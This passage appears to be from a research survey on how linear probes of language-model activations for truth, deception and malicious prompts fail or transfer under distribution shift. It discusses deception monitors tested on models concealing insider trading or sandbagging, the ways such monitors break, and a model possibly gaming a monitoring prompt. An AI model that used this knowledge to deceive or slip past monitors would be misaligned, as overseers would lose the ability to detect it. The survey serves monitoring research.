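Garg trained small transformers to combine simulated studies into one estimate, which requires estimating how much the true effects vary between studies. Garg then probed the models for the total weight the studies deserve. When the data shifted, the probe's $R^2$ fell from 0.64 to 0.40, and the model's own prediction error rose at least twelvefold. But the ceiling had also fallen, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor had risen from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78% of the available range before the shift and 82% after it, so its lower $R^2$ does not show that the model's internal representation failed. For real language tasks, researchers can only estimate the ceiling, but the floor is easier to estimate. When Garg revisited four well-known claims about what language models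 represent, the text alone largely explained some of them.

### Truth and correctness

If a model represented correctness in one consistent way, a probe trained on trivia answers would also detect mistakes in arithmetic. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues tested this in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), using seven datasets covering trivia, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. For each dataset, they trained a probe to predict whether the model's answer was correct, then tested it on the others. Probes transferred between the three factual recall datasets, but the biology and mathematics probes mostly worked only on their own subject.

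The probes' weights also pointed in different directions. For most pairs, their cosine similarity (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular) was below 0.5. The pair with a similarity above 0.7, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, was also one where transfer worked. Azizian and colleagues conclude that the geometry causes the failures, but across all pairs similarity explained only 35% of the variation in how much performance a probe lost. Perpendicular probes can also make identical predictions, for example if two coordinates always hold the same number and each probe uses only one of them.

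Their experiments with mixtures of tasks are more informative. A probe trained on six tasks did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that task. So did the best weighted sum of the six single-task probes, even though the weights were chosen using labelled answers from the seventh task. Yet a probe trained on all seven tasks together did only slightly worse than the specialised ones, so a single direction can work for all seven. The transferred probes therefore missed information that was present, because the six training tasks didn't determine which direction the seventh would need.

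A probe can also fail because it reads a layer where the model hasn't yet computed the answer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." Probes from layer 4 of 32 onward were almost perfect on such statements. But on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia," probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, so they ranked false statements above true ones almost every time. Probes from the middle layers handled negation well.

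A probe with an AUROC close to 0 separates true statements from false ones as well as a probe with an AUROC close to 1, but ranks them in reverse. A probe that detected only whether the city and the country belong together would produce this pattern, because negation reverses the truth of the sentence but leaves the match unchanged. At layer 7, a direction that reverses with negation explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, while a general direction that works for both affirmative and negated sentences explained about 10%. The general direction became dominant by the middle layers. This means the model had largely not computed the truth of the sentence in the early layers, which tests on affirmative statements alone could not reveal.

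No single layer is best for every task, since probes could read the truth of equations such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" only from later layers. Poulis and colleagues also found that asking the model to judge whether a statement is correct changes the directions probes learn, and can help the probes transfer to factual tasks. A probe trained on bare statements may therefore not suit a product whose prompts ask for fact-checking.

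Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether the information itself becomes harder to find in unfamiliar text. They took true and false statements and added typos, negated them, translated them into French and Spanish, or changed the word order to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. They then trained new probes on the altered statements instead of reusing the old ones. To measure how unfamiliar a statement was, they used its perplexity, which for tokens $u_1, \dots, u_N$ is

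$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(u_i \mid u_1, \dots, u_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. For one model family with public training data, Haller and colleagues confirmed that high-perplexity statements contained phrases rarer in that data.

On simple statements in their original form, probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96. Performance fell as perplexity rose in all four model families and on all four datasets. The decline was steepest on MMLU, where it occurred even for questions the model answered correctly. On the simple statements, performance declined faster for P(True), where the model is prompted to judge whether a statement is true, than for the probes.

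The most likely explanation for this loss is that the model represents truth less clearly when the text is unfamiliar. A wrongly fitted direction can't explain it, because each probe had training examples from the shifted data. Some of the loss may come from the text itself, because heavy typos and machine translation can make it harder for anyone to tell whether a statement is true. That would lower the ceiling in Garg's sense, which Haller and colleagues didn't estimate.

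### Deception

Work on deception probes largely starts from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They trained probes on simple examples, such as Llama-3.3-70B's responses when told to be honest or dishonest. They then tested the probes on more realistic scenarios, including ones where the model hides insider trading or deliberately does badly on a test (sandbagging). The probes generalised to these new datasets, with AUROCs from 0.96 to 0.999.

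Later results are less encouraging. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data but collapsed when the style of the text changed. Kumar tested several explanations, including that the probes only detected the model's uncertainty, measured by the entropy of its output. Removing everything that entropy could explain changed the AUROC by at most 0.004, so this wasn't the reason.

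Probes that used at least five dimensions recovered the deception signal, while the best single direction reached an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, which is evidence against the hypothesis that a single direction represents deception. Probes trained on more varied styles had an average AUROC of about 0.98 on styles they hadn't seen, so the original probes had missed information that was present. The narrow training data also explained why probes had seemed more fragile in larger models.

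Good transfer results can also mislead. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on a small Qwen model's lies about one kind of fact detected its lies about other kinds perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000 in all six combinations. But the researchers had used the same template to produce the lies for every kind of fact, and they acknowledge that the probes may have recognised it. The AUROC was at least 0.965 at every layer, including the earliest, which is what a surface cue would produce. A cross-dataset test reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut differs between the datasets. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* reports a related weakness in probes for evaluation awareness, which respond mostly to the structured format of benchmark prompts.

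*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) is more favourable to probes. Its probes learned from small sets of true and false facts, and the choice of facts explained only 2.5% of the variation in how well they detected deception elsewhere. The researchers interpret this as evidence that probes detect intent rather than particular content. The result does suggest that the topic matters little, but changing the topic can't show whether probes detect an intention to deceive or something else that accompanies every lie in the training data, such as a prompt that tells the model to lie.

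von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, examined such alternatives directly. They built three datasets in which something that usually goes with truth goes with falsehood instead:

- Likelihood. A scoring rule in the prompt rewards wrong answers, and the example answers follow it, so the model becomes more likely to give a false answer than a true one.
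- Persona belief. The prompt tells the model to play someone who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, and who may or may not say so.
- Compliance. The prompt asks for an answer in square brackets. The true answer appears in round brackets, and the false one follows the instruction.

The researchers tested eight earlier probes, and each failed on at least one of the three datasets, although the researchers' own probe passed them all. Many of the earlier probes had apparently learned to detect whether a response was likely or obedient, which correlated with truth in their training data.

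Von Klinski and colleagues also asked three models about 1,500 questions each, prompting them to answer once as a normal assistant and once as a character such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. At first, every false answer came with a character prompt and every true answer with the assistant prompt, so a probe could get a perfect score just by recognising the prompt. The researchers then put both answers under the character prompt, which exposed many more of the probes' errors because the prompt no longer showed which answer was true.

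Some of these may not have been errors. Von Klinski and colleagues count it as a lie when a model playing a flat-earther says that the Earth is flat, because the statement contradicts what the model says as its default assistant and could still mislead a user. But a lie is usually defined as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, and it isn't clear whose beliefs count when a model is playing a character. A probe that follows the character's beliefs is wrong under von Klinski and colleagues' definition but arguably right under the usual one.

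Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have enough examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. If so, some of the poor transfer between deception datasets comes from differences in labelling, which no change to the probe would fix. Poor transfer also affects methods other than linear probes. Models that Anthropic fine-tuned to detect their own lies had an AUROC of 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie but only about 0.70 to 0.75 on others.

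Removing a cue can also change what a label means. A LessWrong forum post, *a deception probe result changed when i averaged different ...*, describes transfer tests on small models with Apollo's sandbagging data. Removing tags from the responses made little difference. Replacing each response with a standard sentence that gave only the chosen answer improved transfer on Llama-3.1-8B and had almost no effect on a Gemma model. The original label depended partly on the model's reasoning, which the standard sentence leaves out. As the post points out, the new sentence may not be deceptive, so this test measures only whether the probe can recover the old label.

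### Malicious requests

Probes for malicious requests have done even worse. Wang and colleagues tested 14, covering seven models and two training sets, including the one that classed every HarmBench prompt as harmless. All 14 were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from their training datasets, but they caught only 0% to 30.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 0.4% to 43.4% of those in AdvBench. They did better on new harmless instructions, classing 79% to 95% correctly.

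A likely reason is that the training data contrasted harmful questions with harmless instructions, while HarmBench and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions. A probe that had learned to tell questions from instructions would miss most of these prompts. The accuracies don't measure how well the probes ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, since a probe with a high AUROC can still miss most attacks at a fixed threshold.

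Wang and colleagues then investigated what the probes had learned, first by training a simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases. On held-out prompts from the training datasets, it was between 84% and 100% accurate, and usually above 95%. Wording alone is therefore enough to classify most of these prompts, although this doesn't prove that the probes relied on it.

Next, they asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content but keep the structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread." They also had it paraphrase the harmless versions. The table shows the share of prompts that probes trained on AdvBench and harmless instructions classified correctly.

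| Model | Original (harmful) | Same structure, harmless | Harmless and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The middle column shows that a familiar sentence structure was usually enough to make the probes flag a prompt as harmful. Content still had some effect, because the probes did not flag about a quarter of the harmless versions, compared with 1% or less of the originals. The last column is weaker evidence than it looks because Wang and colleagues paraphrased only harmless prompts, so a probe that classed any unfamiliar wording as harmless would do equally well. The HarmBench results suggest that some of these probes might do this.

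The probes also reacted to alarming words, raising false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless prompts such as "How to kill a Python process." *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports false-alarm rates of 29% to 42% on similar prompts, but also finds evidence that its probes used more than vocabulary. They clearly beat a word-based classifier on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, though much of this advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts.

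*The Illusion of Intent* reports the most extreme result: removing the most predictive words lowered the AUROC of probes for malicious intent from 1.0 to below 0.10. The researchers take this as a sign that the probes relied on surface cues, which seems right. But if the edit had removed everything the probes could use, the AUROC would have been around 0.5. A value below 0.10 means the activations still separated the two groups well but the probes ranked them backwards, as the early-layer truth probes did with negated sentences.

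Fomin (2026) ran the largest of these tests in *When Benchmarks Lie*, with 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Fomin tested probes on each dataset after training them on all the others (leave-one-dataset-out testing), and compared the results with ordinary cross-validation, where the training and test prompts come from the same datasets.

| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, leave-one-dataset-out | Gap in points |
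|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

Part of this gap probably comes from differences in threshold between probes rather than poor ranking within each dataset. The leave-one-dataset-out figures pool scores from 17 probes (Fomin merged two similar datasets), and the best threshold varied widely from probe to probe. A harmless prompt scored by one probe can score higher than an attack scored by another, even if each probe ranks its own dataset correctly.

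Eleven of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe could do well in cross-validation by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. That can't fully explain the gap, which was 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt. On one of these, where half the prompts are attacks, Llama-3.1-8B's probe was 94.5% accurate when the dataset was included in training and 69.1% accurate when it wasn't. The activations evidently contained something that separates the attacks in that dataset, but a probe trained only on the other datasets didn't learn to use it.

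Fomin looked for shortcuts using a sparse autoencoder. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ in a classifier trained on all the datasets, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight when dataset $i$ is left out, the feature's retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A feature with a retention near 1 keeps nearly all its weight whichever dataset is left out. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was 0.5 or lower. One feature looked useful because it fired mostly on attacks, but it kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was left out. At the 0.5 cutoff, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features (28%) were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 44% on Gemma-3-27B. The Llama figure ranges from 14% to 56% depending on the cutoff.

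Deleting all 14 shortcut features changed the pooled AUROC by only 0.1 points, so Fomin doesn't claim that they cause the gap, and suggests that other features make up for the deleted ones. Low retention may sometimes be harmless. If two features usually fire together, a classifier can move weight from one to the other when the training data change, and its predictions will stay almost the same.

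Another experiment removed the 16 directions in the raw activations that best identify which dataset a prompt came from. Average accuracy on unseen datasets fell by 1.75 points, though it should have risen if these directions held only shortcuts. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one dataset of attacks hidden in emails and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, which hides instructions in the output of software tools. The same directions apparently carry information about both the source of a prompt and whether it is an attack. This may be why none of the seven standard remedies that Fomin tried gained more than 0.7 points.

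The label "malicious" is also part of the problem, because here it covers requests for dangerous content, jailbreaks, instructions hidden in documents, and attempts to get a model to reveal a password. A hidden instruction to email someone's search history has none of the content that makes a request for weapons dangerous, so there is no particular reason to expect a probe trained mostly on one kind of attack to detect another. But the label can't explain all the failures. When InjecAgent was left out of training, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the InjecAgent attacks and the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none, although the prompts and labels were identical.

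## Experiments that change the probe so that it transfers

Many probes that failed in cross-dataset tests missed information that was in the activations, so changing how a probe reads activations, or what it trains on, might help it transfer. According to the theory, researchers should look for a score that means the same thing in every source dataset and, if they have labelled examples from the target, use those examples to choose among candidate probes.

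### Restricting the probe to a few directions

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on 231 responses, 172 of them deceptive, that Llama-3.1-8B gave in simple role-play scenarios. They tested it on Apollo Research's sandbagging scenario and insider-trading scenarios. In one of the insider-trading scenarios, the model acts as a trader and decides whether to report that it used inside information.

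They described the activations by their principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the training activations vary along them, and kept the top 100. They then searched for a subset that transfers:

1. Start with no components.
2. Try adding each remaining component. Each time, train a probe on the role-play data using only the chosen components, and measure its AUROC on labelled target examples.
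3. Keep the component that helps most, and repeat until no addition raises AUROC by more than 0.001.

The search chose about 15 components for the insider-trading reports and 14 for sandbagging.

They also tried choosing components without target data. GPT-5-mini read the role-play examples at the two extremes of each component, described the contrast, and rated from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6, so they used the 19 that scored 6 in two runs.

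| Probe | Uses target labels? | AUROC, insider-trading reports | AUROC, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play data, full activations | No | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-play data, components chosen by GPT-5-mini | No | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-play data, components chosen by the search | Yes | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Target data, top 100 components | Yes | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The search result is an upper bound on transfer, not an estimate of how a probe would do on an unfamiliar distribution. Yoo and Skapars measured AUROC on examples held out from the search, but the search still used about 200 labelled insider-trading reports to choose which components to keep. An operator with that many labels could do slightly better by training on the target directly. The result does show that a probe can learn the right weights from the role-play data once the components have been chosen some other way.

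The right directions are hard to choose. The components with the most variance did much worse than the search on both of these targets, and the components with the largest weights in the original probe transferred no better than the full activations. The search also chose different components for different targets, and no component was chosen for all three scenarios (the two in the table and a third, in which the trader has to confirm an earlier lie). This is only weak evidence against a single set of directions for deception, because a greedy search can pick different components by chance.

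Invariant causal prediction compares each component's relation to deception across several sources, but this experiment had only one source. Instead, GPT-5-mini guessed which contrasts depend on the wording of the role-play, which is the kind of background knowledge that goes into a selection diagram. Its guesses were imperfect. For example, it gave only 3 out of 10 to a component that contrasts medical leave with project updates, although the search had chosen that component for both targets in the table.

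Yoo and Skapars didn't test whether the model uses the selected components. Measuring transfer doesn't require that test, but their descriptions of what the components encode rest only on examples, so they list its absence as a limitation. They suggest testing this by deleting the components while the model runs.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, ran a causal test on probes for a person's birth year. They replaced the activation's value along the probe's direction with its value for someone born in another decade, and checked whether Llama-2-7B's predicted decade changed to match. With an ordinary least-squares probe, the error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Penalising large weights in the probe reduced the error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 achieved by distributed alignment search, which finds a direction by optimising the intervention itself.

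The reason is visible in the formula for the weight that regression gives to each principal component:

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

Here $\mathrm{cov}$ is the component's covariance with the target variable, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, and $n$ is the number of examples. A component with a covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.0001 gets a weight of 10 without a penalty, but about 0.01 if $\lambda/n = 0.1$. The same penalty only reduces the weight of a component with a covariance of 0.5 and a variance of 1 from 0.50 to 0.45.

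A large weight on a direction that barely varies in the source data should also make a probe fragile, because even a small shift in that direction on a new dataset would change the score a lot. Emneby and colleagues didn't test their probes on shifted data, though. A penalty also can't fully fix the problem, since Yoo and Skapars' original probe already had one and still scored 0.606 on sandbagging.

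### Asking the model a question before reading its activations

In prompted probing, the operator adds a prompt such as "Does the passage contain violence?" after the text and trains a probe on the activation at the end of the prompt. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, tested this on GPT-4o with passages that experts had labelled for harassment and violence. They trained probes on English and tested them on other languages, and also tested transfer between conversations and isolated messages. Among probes that did equally well on the original distribution, prompted probes matched or beat ordinary ones on the shifted data for both categories under both shifts.

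David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, asked which part of the instruction helps. They used leave-one-dataset-out testing on 13 benchmarks, nine of which contain malicious prompts. To make AUROC comparable across benchmarks, they ranked each benchmark's malicious prompts against the same pool of harmless ones. The table shows the average change in AUROC, in points, for a probe that reads a single token.

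| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| Read the message carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| Make a two-way decision, in no set format | +2.14 | −0.25 | +0.41 |
| Classify the message by length | −1.56 | +1.22 | +3.09 |
| Classify it by grammar | +2.00 | +0.85 | +2.33 |
| Classify it as A or B, with no meaning given | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
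| Classify it as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

Asking for a meaningless A or B worked about as well as naming the real categories. David and Fomin conclude that the gain in ranking comes from the request to classify, not from the criterion. That fits most of the table, but on Llama the results for classifying by length and by grammar differ by 3.6 points, almost as much as the largest gain. The criterion can evidently matter, even if the relevant criterion has no special advantage.

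Naming the real categories did help when false positives were held at 1%. It raised recall by 19.6 points on Llama and 24.2 on Gemma, while the A/B request lowered it by 8.4 on Llama and raised it by 17.6 on Gemma. On Qwen, both raised recall by between 4 and 5 points. Naming the categories therefore makes sense for an operator who needs few false alarms.

The finding about classification also depends on which tokens the probe reads. David and Fomin tested four probe designs that combine activations from every token. Averaged over these designs at the layers used for the main results, adding the fact about the ocean raised AUROC by 1.5 points on Llama and 2.0 on Gemma, while adding the malicious-or-benign request raised it by 1.9 and 2.7. Most of the benefit for these probes therefore came from adding any text at all.

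On Gemma, added text made the model's internal representations of the benchmarks more alike. For each source of attacks, David and Fomin took the average difference between malicious and harmless activations. Without added text, these directions were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.18, but the similarity rose to 0.90 when the added text was a request to classify. This increase in similarity can't explain the results on Llama, where the directions already transferred well without added text and the single-token probe still had the largest gain.

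The operator has made the text at the reading position identical in every distribution, which removes one source of shift. But the same score can still mean different things in different datasets. David and Fomin say that their gain is in ranking, not calibration, so their result doesn't show that the score passes the invariance test.

Prompted probing also depends on how the model reacts to the question. Tillman and Mossing warn that a model whose training rewards deception might treat a monitoring prompt as a cue to call unsafe outputs safe. Ordinary probes provide no such cue because they read activations from the normal run.

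### Reading sparse features instead of raw activations

A sparse autoencoder's encoder turns an activation into a long list of feature values, most of them zero. The autoencoder then rebuilds the activation from these values using a dictionary, which holds one direction for each feature. If the features correspond to concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them should have less opportunity to learn shortcuts.

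*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on eight shifted datasets. Two came from GLUE-X, an existing benchmark, and the researchers made the other six, for example by translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Probes on sparse features often transferred worse than logistic regression on raw activations. Tillman and Mossing found the same in two of their four cases, although their sparse probes did well without a shift.

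To find shortcuts, Kantamneni and colleagues asked a language model to rank features by relevance, then dropped the lowest-ranked ones. This raised AUROC on two shifted tasks by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the shift had lowered it. One reason the gain was small is that relevant features could themselves be too narrow. The best feature for detecting the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 after translation into French, where it didn't respond to the phrase at all. A person who read its description, "mentions of living rooms", would have expected it to work in French too.

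Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, studied another reason for failure, which is that a network may represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions. Take three concepts with strengths $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$, which are never negative, and suppose the model represents them as arrows 120° apart in a plane. In the training data, concept 2 appears with either concept 1 or concept 3, but concepts 1 and 3 never appear together. The only straight boundary that perfectly detects concept 1 in these data is equivalent to checking the sign of

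$$q = z_1 - z_3$$

The probe is always right in training. When concepts 1 and 3 do appear together, it misses concept 1 whenever concept 3 is stronger. The activation still determines whether concept 1 is present, because each pair of concepts produces activations in its own third of the plane.

Sparse coding recovers the concepts by solving a small optimisation problem for each activation $y$. Given a dictionary $W$, it finds the features $h$ that minimise

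$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert y - Wh \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises using many features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that if 100 of a million concepts are active at once, nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery needs about 20,000. Many language models have around 4,000 dimensions.

On synthetic data with unseen combinations of concepts, sparse coding with the true dictionary was about 97% accurate for every number of concepts tested, up to 10,000. With a dictionary learned from the data, it reached 92% for up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With more concepts, it failed to learn a good dictionary and was less accurate than the probe.

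The abstract on the conference's proceedings page and the updated full text, both by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, give conflicting explanations of why sparse autoencoders failed on these data. The abstract attributes the failure to the encoder and reports that solving for each sample's features substantially improves performance, even with the autoencoder's own dictionary. The full text attributes it to the dictionary, whose directions were substantially wrong, and reports that solving for each sample's features instead of using the encoder did not close the gap. The full text is the better source because it describes the experiments that separate the two explanations.

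Nobody has shown that sparse coding keeps a probe on a real language model accurate when concepts appear in new combinations. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding was 95.8% accurate, a linear probe 95.6%, and a sparse autoencoder 94.6%, but the test data came from the same distribution as the training data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts in natural text.

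Of the repairs, sparse coding comes closest to meeting the needs of invariant causal prediction, because it is meant to produce the list of candidate features. When a shift changes only how concepts are combined, and the label depends on one concept in a fixed way, a feature that correctly captures that concept will keep predicting the label. The "living room" feature shows that current dictionaries can be far from capturing concepts correctly.

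### Training for invariance, or on more varied data

A developer with several datasets can pool them or add a penalty that discourages the probe from using whatever differs between them. A common choice is domain-adversarial training, in which a second classifier is trained to identify which dataset an example came from, and the probe's features are trained to make that classifier fail. *You Only Pass Once* (2026) applies this to a signal for whether a model has enough information to answer a question, and reports an AUROC on a new dataset of 0.879 without the penalty and of 0.877, 0.784 and 0.833 as the penalty's weight increased. Adversarial training was also among the standard remedies that had almost no effect on Fomin's malicious-prompt probes.

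The theory explains why this penalty can do harm. With $\phi$ for the probe's features, $Y$ for the label and $E$ for the dataset, domain-adversarial training pushes towards

$$\phi \perp E \quad \text{instead of} \quad Y \perp E \mid \phi$$

If attacks make up 80% of the prompts in one dataset and 5% in another, a perfect attack detector will give the two datasets very different scores. The adversarial penalty would count this difference against the detector, even though a given score means the same thing in both datasets.

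Invariant risk minimization comes closer to the right condition. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) combined it with a domain-adversarial penalty to train a detector of unfaithful reasoning, meaning written reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. The detector is meant to give the same verdict when someone paraphrases or translates the reasoning. It changed its verdict 64% less often than the best alternative trained once. But its combined robustness score was 0.72, compared with 0.71 for averaging four copies of a detector trained from different random seeds. More than 80% of the unstable verdicts came from random variation between runs rather than the shifts. The detector also declined to judge 51% of cases.

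None of these experiments shows a clear advantage for an invariance penalty over simpler training, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found the same outside language models. Training on more varied data has worked better. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reports that truth probes transferred better after training on statements and their opposites, such as "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons. This breaks the correlation between truth and features that don't reverse when a statement does. Kumar's deception probes likewise transferred to new styles after training on a variety of styles.

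Variety in the training data seems to matter more than the number of examples. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), a probe trained on many datasets gained little from more than 800 examples per dataset. This fits the theory, because more examples from the same source can't show which relations change between sources.

But it is hard to know in advance which kind of variety will help. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* found that the instruction used to produce the training lies had the most influence on how well a deception probe worked, and that the best instruction differed between test sets. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Models have some truth directions that work across domains and others that work in one domain and are no better than guessing in most others. A pooled probe can use both kinds, and its training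 data may not penalise it for using the narrow ones.

Training on many datasets does not guarantee transfer either. *Latent Undertow* (2026) trained five types of probe to detect malicious prompts, using 28 datasets at a time and testing on a 29th. All five were less than 3% accurate on one held-out dataset, APIGenMT. *Latent Undertow* attributes this to a shift in the scale of the scores, which meant the fixed threshold of 0.5 no longer separated the classes.

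## Direct comparisons of activation-based and behavioural signals

An operator who doubts that a probe will transfer could monitor what the model writes instead. Choosing between the two requires studies that test both on the same behaviour, ideally after a distribution shift. Few such studies exist, and many of them compare the signals only on the source distribution, so they don't show which one would keep predicting behaviour after a shift.

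### Why probes need a text-only baseline

A probe that predicts refusals may be doing no more than counting words. To check this, researchers train a second classifier on the text alone, as Wang and colleagues did for malicious prompts, with the same labels and the same split into training and test examples. The usual choice is logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which give word $t$ in text $d$ the weight

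$$\mathrm{tfidf}(t, d) = \mathrm{tf}(t, d) \cdot \log \frac{N}{n_t}$$

Here $\mathrm{tf}(t,d)$ is how often the word occurs in the text, $N$ is the number of texts, and $n_t$ is the number that contain the word. A word that occurs in every text gets a weight of zero.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* sets a rule that a probe counts as evidence of internal information only if it is more accurate than both a text classifier and a constant guess of the more common outcome. The constant guess can be hard to beat because always predicting "no refusal" is right 81% of the time on this study's questions.

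Some probes beat text baselines only narrowly. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares probes for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) with TF-IDF on the model's responses. The probes' AUROC was 0.01 to 0.03 higher on Gemma-3-12B and 0.03 to 0.08 higher on Llama-3.1-8B. In *Before the Choice* (2026), the researchers chose a target they hoped surface cues wouldn't reveal, but a classifier using seven text features and the model's observed choice outperformed the probe, scoring 0.195 against 0.020.

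The baseline must also be given the same text as the probe. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports that probes beat a classifier trained on the prompt only modestly when they read activations from before the model's reasoning, but substantially when they read activations from after it. The later activations also reflect the written reasoning, which the prompt classifier is not given. The larger lead therefore shows that the reasoning added information, but that information might be just as easy to get from the written reasoning itself.

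A probe that beats a TF-IDF classifier has used something that word counts miss, such as the meaning of a sentence. This is a modest result, because a text classifier could in principle be a copy of the whole model and compute everything the activations contain. If the probe and the TF-IDF classifier tie on the source data, they could still fail in different ways when the wording changes, so both have to be tested on shifted data to find out which signal will transfer.

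### Predicting success and failure

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained linear probes to predict whether a model would solve a maths or coding problem before it had written anything. They compared the probes with TF-IDF and question length. The table gives AUROC for five of their settings.

| Model and measure of success | Probe | TF-IDF | Question length |
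|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, maths, single answer | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, maths, single answer | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, maths, low reasoning effort, majority of five answers | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, maths, high reasoning effort, majority of five answers | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, code, any of five answers | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

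The probes usually did better, sometimes by a wide margin, but question length alone beat one of them and TF-IDF beat another. Most of these tests involved no shift, since the training and test problems came from the same datasets. The two partial exceptions were AIME-2025, a maths competition used only for testing, and the coding problems, which were split by date. The maths scores are averages over three datasets, so they don't show how the probes did on AIME-2025 alone.

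More reasoning made GPT-OSS-20B's success harder to predict in advance. Between low and high effort, its success rate rose from 87% to 92%, while the linear probe's AUROC fell by 0.14. A small neural network using the same activations still reached an AUROC of 0.76 at high effort, so the activations contained some information that the linear probe couldn't use.

A text classifier has much more information to use once the model has written out its reasoning. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard maths problems. Its text baseline used eleven features of the finished reasoning, such as how often the model checks its work or backtracks, where the final answer appears, and how long the sentences are. This baseline predicted whether the answer was correct with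 an AUROC of 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one. The hidden-state probe reached 0.81 for both.

The probe did not lead by 0.05, the minimum set in advance for crediting the hidden states. Adding its score to the eleven features did improve the prediction, so the probe had some information that the features lacked. The test problems were new but came from the same datasets as the training problems, so this comparison involved no distribution shift either.

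Subhnil and colleagues also tried to find the step at which a failed attempt became unrecoverable. They sampled several continuations from different points in the reasoning and looked for the step after which the share that reached the right answer stayed at or below 10%. For the 4-billion-parameter model, this step typically came about 70% of the way through. A rule that always picks a step at a fixed fraction of the length therefore did fairly well, and a probe trained to find the step didn't beat it in any of ten runs. An average of five probes did beat it under one of two training setups. The labels are noisy because each rests on only 4 to 16 continuations per point, so the probes could have missed a weak signal in the activations.

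### Telling a failing run from a hard task

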